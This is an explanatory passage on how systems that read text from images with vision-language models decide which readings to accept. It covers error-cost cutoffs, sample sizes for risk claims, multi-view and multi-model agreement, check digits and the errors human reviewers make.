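The system in the earlier example got 792 of its 800 accepted readings right, so its selective risk is 8/800, or 1%. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) defines selective risk more generally as the average loss on the accepted cases, so a tenfold dose error can count for more than a misspelled street name.

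A stricter cutoff usually lowers the risk, but it also lowers coverage. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Consensus Entropy, measured this on the 10,000 questions of OCRBench v2 by keeping only the Gemini Pro answers that agreed closely enough with other models' answers.

| Answers kept | Average score (0–1) |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.520 |
| 45% | 0.652 |
| 17% | 0.743 |
| 10% | 0.790 |

The score was still only 0.79 after nine tenths of the answers were discarded. Some of the questions involve mathematics, so not all of the remaining errors are misreadings.

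Limiting risk can also mean withholding most of the correct answers. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (2024) limited BLIP2, an older VLM, to 10% risk on a set of questions about photographs. The model answered fewer than 4% of the questions and withheld about 94% of its correct answers.

With a perfect signal, a system would withhold only its wrong answers. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) uses this as the upper limit when comparing models. It finds that a more accurate model doesn't always answer more questions at low risk, because the model also has to rank its right answers above its wrong ones.

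### When a wrong reading costs 200 times a review

The right cutoff depends on what errors and reviews cost. Suppose a review costs 1 unit and always finds the error, while accepting a wrong reading costs 200 units. If a reading has a probability p of being wrong, accepting it costs 200p on average. Accepting is therefore cheaper than reviewing when

200p < 1, or p < 1/200 = 0.5%.

A reading with a 98% chance of being right should go to review under this rule, because the expected loss from accepting it is 200 × 0.02 = 4 units.

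The rule applies to each reading separately, so a low selective risk doesn't justify accepting every reading. Suppose a system accepts 900 readings with an error probability of 0.1% and 100 with an error probability of 2.1%. The expected number of errors is 0.9 + 2.1 = 3 in 1,000 readings, a selective risk of 0.3%. But accepting the 100 doubtful readings has an expected cost of 420 units, while reviewing them would cost only 100.

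Different fields need different cutoffs for the chance of error. The cutoff is 5% if a wrong postcode is 20 times as bad as having to review the reading, and 0.01% if a wrong dose is 10,000 times as bad.

### How many test cases it takes

A developer who wants to claim a risk below 0.5% has to test for it. If the true error rate among accepted readings is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent accepted readings is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

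(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 600, r is 0.498%, so 600 accepted readings without an error only just support the claim. A single error raises the bound to about 0.79%, and the developer would then need about 950 accepted readings in total, with no further errors, to bring it back under 0.5%. For the dose, which has a cutoff of 0.01%, the developer would need about 30,000 accepted readings without an error.

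Even a system with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the permitted rate, has a 45% chance of failing this test by making at least one error in 600 readings.

The 600 readings must all be accepted and independent. A system with 40% coverage therefore needs about 1,500 test cases. Twenty lines from each of 30 prescriptions are not 600 independent cases, because one doctor's handwriting can cause the same error many times. The developer must also fix the cutoff before the test, because this bound doesn't apply to the best of ten cutoffs tried on the same readings.

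Even then, the bound covers only the average risk on readings like those in the test. It would not reveal the 100 doubtful readings in the earlier example.

### Reading the same image five times

Gong, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausibility to Verifiability*, propose an acceptance rule that works without access to a model's internals. Their Geometric Risk Controller compares a model's readings of slightly different views of one image. For each cropped piece of text, it takes these steps:

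1. It makes four altered copies of the image by shifting, cropping or rescaling it slightly. The model reads the original and the copies with the same prompt and no randomness.
2. It removes differences in spacing and, for some tasks, in capitalisation.
3. It estimates from the visible text how long a reading could be, and discards any that are longer. If fewer than three readings remain, it abstains.
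4. It finds the most common reading. If there is a tie, it abstains.
5. It calculates q, the share of the remaining readings that match the most common one, and Δ, their average edit distance from it as a fraction of the longer string. It accepts the most common reading if q ≥ τ and Δ ≤ 0.4.

The team fixed three values of τ before the tests: 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The main results use 0.5.

Suppose the five readings are "75 mg" three times and "15 mg" twice. Then q is 0.6. The two doses differ in one of five characters, so Δ is (2 × 0.2)/5, or 0.08. The controller would abstain at the strictest setting, but at the middle setting it accepts "75 mg" even though two of the five views gave a different dose.

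The two looser settings require little agreement. With five readings and no tie, the most common reading always has at least 40% of the votes, so a τ of 0.1 rejects nothing. A τ of 0.5 rejects only cases in which two readings match and the other three all differ. A τ of 0.9 requires every remaining reading to match, and it is the only one of the three settings that makes sense for a dose.

Gong and colleagues' controller relies on the assumption that if a reading stays the same when the image is changed slightly, the image probably supports it. They don't claim a statistical guarantee. They contrast the controller with conformal risk control, which uses labelled cases to choose a cutoff that keeps the expected loss below a set limit. That guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

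The team tested three small models on cropped words from two collections of scene text. The results below are for the larger collection, IIIT5K, with τ set to 0.5. The confidence cutoff is a simpler method that uses average token probability. It accepts about as many readings as the controller.

| Model | Accepted by the controller | Mean CER, no check | Mean CER, confidence cutoff | Mean CER, controller |
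| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Phi3 (3.8B) | 89.5% | 110.5% | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| Gemma3 (4B) | 94.9% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| GLM-OCR | 95.7% | 6.3% | 4.4% | 4.0% |

LLaVA-Phi3 improved most because it sometimes kept writing long after the visible text had ended. Without a check, its worst 1% of readings had a CER above 3,000%. GLM-OCR, a model built for transcription, did only slightly better with the controller than with the confidence cutoff.

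The paper's main measure of harm is the rate of "catastrophic" readings, those with a CER of at least 200%. For LLaVA-Phi3 on IIIT5K, this rate fell from 33.7 to 0.3 per thousand. But reading "75 mg" as "15 mg" has a CER of only 20%, so the most dangerous errors in a pharmacy would not count as catastrophic. Ordinary error rates are also still high. A mean CER of 8.4% is about the same as getting one letter wrong in half of all accepted six-letter words.

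The catastrophic rates also seem to use the wrong denominator. On the second collection, ICDAR 2013, LLaVA-Phi3's rate at the strictest setting was 0.9 per thousand, which is consistent with one failure in all 1,095 test images. The controller accepted only about 748 of those images, so one failure would give a selective risk of 1.3 per thousand.

Requiring full agreement across views lowered coverage on IIIT5K to 67.7% for LLaVA-Phi3 and 90.5% for GLM-OCR. LLaVA-Phi3 took 4.5 times as long with five views as with one. The same model reads every view and can make the same mistake in all of them, as some of the published examples show.

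### Varying the model instead of the image

In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) keep the image fixed and vary the model. They use variational training, which finds a mean and a variance for each of the model's weights instead of the single value that ordinary training finds. Together, these means and variances describe a range of plausible models.

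To answer a question, the team draws 64 sets of weights from that range and runs the model with each. For the answer with the highest average probability, μ is that average and σ is the standard deviation across the runs. The confidence score is

g = μ − σ.

Suppose two answers each have an average probability of 0.90, but σ is 0.02 for the first and 0.15 for the second. Their scores are 0.88 and 0.75, so a cutoff of 0.80 accepts only the first.

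These are the shares of questions about photographs that the largest model, BEiT-3 large, could answer within three limits on risk. Dropout is an older method that switches off random parts of the network in each run.

| Method | Risk of 0.5% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, one run | 21.63% | 32.15% | 63.19% |
| Ordinary training with dropout, 64 runs | 25.28% | 34.52% | 63.00% |
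| Variational training, one run | 25.32% | 35.35% | 64.83% |
| Variational training, 64 runs | 28.13% | 37.05% | 64.68% |

The gain is largest at the strictest limit, where it matters most. Even so, the best version declined 72% of the questions at that limit, though it could answer about 79% of all questions correctly. The coverage figures are also somewhat optimistic because the team chose the cutoffs on the test questions, as it acknowledges. It also reports that results became too noisy below a risk of about 0.5%.

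Wieczorek and colleagues also claim that their method consistently beats dropout. But on their second dataset, which tests reasoning about pairs of images, dropout did slightly better for the same model at a risk of 0.5%, with 33.21% coverage against 32.89%.

The study's models choose from a fixed list of answers, 3,129 for the questions about photographs, so the study doesn't test transcription of text such as a serial number, which can be almost any string. A clinic that uses a commercial VLM also couldn't retrain it this way, but could send it five versions of a picture.

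### Agreement between different readers

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) found that, on financial documents, agreement among a VLM's repeated answers detected wrong values no better than the model's confidence from a single call. The AUROC for both lay between 0.54 and 0.74. Many of the errors were systematic, so the model returned the same wrong value every time.

A second reader helps only where its errors differ from the first reader's. Suppose two readers each misread 5% of images and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer half the time. The system accepts a reading when they agree. The table compares independent errors with a case in which the second reader also misreads 40% of the images that the first reader misreads.

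| Share of all readings | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 90.25% | 92% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 2% |
| Same wrong answer | 0.125% | 1% |
| **Selective risk** | 0.14% | 1.1% |

The pair of readers easily meets the 0.5% risk limit when their errors are independent. If they share errors, the pair's risk is more than twice the limit, even though each reader is just as accurate and the two agree more often.

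*When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) measured shared errors on 781 images of text in misleading surroundings. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave identical readings for 474 of them, and 18 of those readings (3.80%) were wrong. A fourth model, Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, matched all 18 wrong readings but differed on 165 of the right ones. Requiring all four to match therefore cut coverage from 61% to 40% of images and raised selective risk, the error rate among accepted readings, from 3.80% to 5.83%. These images were meant to mislead, so shared errors are probably less common on ordinary signs.

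Using models from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on text questions and found that two of them, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. According to the paper, the two had no known public link. It also found that more accurate models tended to share more errors, so replacing both readers with more accurate ones may make the check less independent.

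A majority vote has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice questions make this more likely than free transcription does, because they offer only a few wrong answers.

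Agreement between programs is more useful for deciding whether to accept a reading than for choosing one. *VERDICT: Agreement Beats Pixel-Space Verification in Real-Document OCSR* (2026) tested both uses on four collections of images, with software that reads drawings of molecules. When the system had to answer every time, choosing by agreement changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +3.4 percentage points compared with the best single program. When it accepted a reading only if at least three programs agreed, the error rate among accepted readings fell by a factor of 1.8 to 11.8, and the system still answered for between 52.5% and 95.0% of the images.

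Errors should be more independent when a VLM is paired with pipeline OCR than when it is paired with another VLM. Pipeline OCR depends less on a language prior, as PaddleOCR's results on random strings suggest, and Karamolegkou and colleagues found some kinds of error only in VLMs. If the VLM reads "MMOTEL" as "MOTEL" and the OCR recogniser reads it as "MMQTEL", the outputs differ and the system can hold the reading. Both could still misread a badly printed 1 as a 7, so the pair needs a test on the documents it will read.

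Requiring two readers to agree reduces the number of readings the system can accept, especially for handwriting. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared Amazon's Textract with Tesseract on 400,000 scanned pages. On handwritten pages, the two programs shared only 9% of their words. On about 21,000 pages of all kinds, one program returned text and the other returned none. If the second reader can't read a page, its disagreement is almost no evidence about whether the first is right, and the system will send nearly all such pages to review.

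How the system compares the readings also matters. GPT-4o tended to answer a question about a receipt with a whole sentence, while other models returned only "11.90". Zhang and colleagues' software counted this as disagreement. After they removed the extra words, accuracy on the answers with the most agreement rose from 84.4% to 93.0%. But a comparison that ignores too much can accept wrong readings. *When VLMs Trust Context* loosened its comparison for the three models and accepted 19 more readings, 10 of which were wrong. A comparison should ignore the words around a value but still require every character of the value to match.

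Zhang and colleagues send an image to a stronger VLM when the first models disagree about it. On OCRBench, they sent 7.3% of the images, which raised the score from 902 to 907 out of 1,000. The stronger model also receives the earlier readings, so it may repeat a mistake in them instead of checking the image independently.

### Check digits, registries and permitted ranges

Some checks don't need another reader. Many product codes end in a check digit, which software can calculate from the other digits. In the modulus-10 system on retail barcodes, it multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3, and the check digit brings the total to a multiple of 10. For a shortened code that starts with 4127, the sum is

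4 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 7 × 3 = 30.

The check digit is therefore 0, and the full code is 41270. If a model reads the 1 as a 7, the total becomes 48 and the code fails the check. This system catches every error in a single digit, because no such error can change the total by a multiple of 10. It misses some swaps. For example, exchanging the 2 and the 7 gives 41720, which passes because its total is 20.

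An invented code passes the check about one time in ten, because only one of the ten possible last digits fits. Suppose 20 of 1,000 codes are invented at random and the other 980 are correct. The check rejects about 18 of the 20, which leaves 2 wrong codes among the 982 accepted, or 0.2%. That meets the 0.5% limit, but only because few codes were invented. If half of the codes were invented, about 9% of the accepted ones would be wrong.

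Wrong codes aren't always random. If a VLM returns another product's code from the same delivery note, the check digit will always be right, so checking it won't catch the error.

Retrying until a code passes would defeat the purpose of the check. Each random guess has a 10% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A code that fails the check should go to another reader.

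Names and doses usually have no check digit, so a system has to compare them with a registry or a permitted range. A registry can't catch a misreading that is the name of another real medicine, as the prescription apps showed, and a range can't catch a wrong dose that falls within it. If the permitted range is 10 to 80 mg, the system will catch "75 mg" misread as "750 mg" but not as "15 mg".

A registry is more useful when it connects two things that the system reads separately. If a package shows both a product code and a name, the system can look up the code and compare the registered name with the one it read. A wrong name then passes only if the code is also misread as the one registered to that name. This protection disappears if the VLM recognises the package and supplies both from memory, so it's better to read the code with a barcode scanner or pipeline OCR. An invoice total can be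 checked in a similar way, since the prices and tax have to add up to it.

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* combined a VLM's confidence with evidence from OCR, the page layout and validation checks. This raised the AUROC for detecting wrong values to 0.99 on synthetic invoices with clean templates, and to between 0.91 and 0.93 on the two collections of real documents. The most useful evidence varied with the documents, so these scores don't show how well the validation checks would work alone.

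### Human review

Readings that fail these checks usually go to a person, who needs to see the image beside the reading. A reviewer who sees only "15 mg" can judge whether the dose is plausible, but a hallucinated dose is usually plausible too. The crop should be large enough to show each character and include the rest of the line, so that the reviewer can tell which medicine the dose belongs to. Reviewers also need an "unreadable" button so that they don't have to guess when they can't read the text.

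Showing reviewers the model's reading saves typing but can influence what they see in the image, as probably happened when the developer of the Bangladeshi app confirmed the wrong medicine. For doses and identity numbers, it would be safer for reviewers to type what the image shows before they see the model's reading. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for fields where an error has serious consequences.

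People and models can also make the same mistake. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a way to transcribe historical documents with two pairs of models, in which a person checks a pair's reading only where its two models disagree. Two errors remained in the published analysis. In one, the accent in the surname "Douvillé" looked like a speck of dirt. Llama and Grok both left it out, so the reviewer for that pair did not check it. In the other, Claude and Qwen both added a letter to a street name and wrote "Taitbout". The other pair disagreed about the name, but the person who reviewed it also chose "Taitbout". The paper attributes this error to unclear print. Taitbout is also a real street in Paris, so familiarity may have misled the person as well as the models.

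A system's error rate therefore has to include the reviewers' errors. Suppose 300 of 10,000 readings are wrong. The system accepts 8,000, of which 40 are wrong, and sends the other 2,000 to review, of which 260 are wrong. Reviewers miss 10% of the errors and wrongly change 0.5% of the correct readings.

| Source of error | Wrong readings |
| --- | --- |
| Accepted automatically | 40 |
| Missed by reviewers | 26 |
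| Introduced by reviewers | 9 |
| **Total** | 75 |

The selective risk is 0.5%, as intended, but 0.75% of the final readings are wrong. The reviews take almost 17 hours of work at 30 seconds each. If the clinic has only one reviewer, a queue will build up, and the reviewer may start approving readings without looking closely.

Reviewers' errors change the cost rule too. Let m be the share of wrong readings that reviewers miss and f the share of correct readings that they spoil. Accepting is now cheaper when

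200p < 1 + 200 × (pm + (1 − p)f).

With m at 10% and f at zero, the cutoff rises only from 0.5% to 0.56%. With f at 0.5%, it rises to 1.1%, because sending a correct reading to review now carries a risk. The cutoff is higher because review is less useful, not because the readings are safer, so improving review may do more good than accepting more readings automatically.

To estimate m, the share of errors that reviewers miss, a clinic can mix readings with known errors into the queue. It needs many of them, because even if reviewers miss 10 out of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The clinic should also send reviewers a random sample of the accepted readings, since otherwise nobody would find the errors among them. If reviewers find no errors in 600 accepted readings but miss 10% of errors, the upper bound on the selective risk is about 0.55%, compared with 0.5% if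 they missed none.
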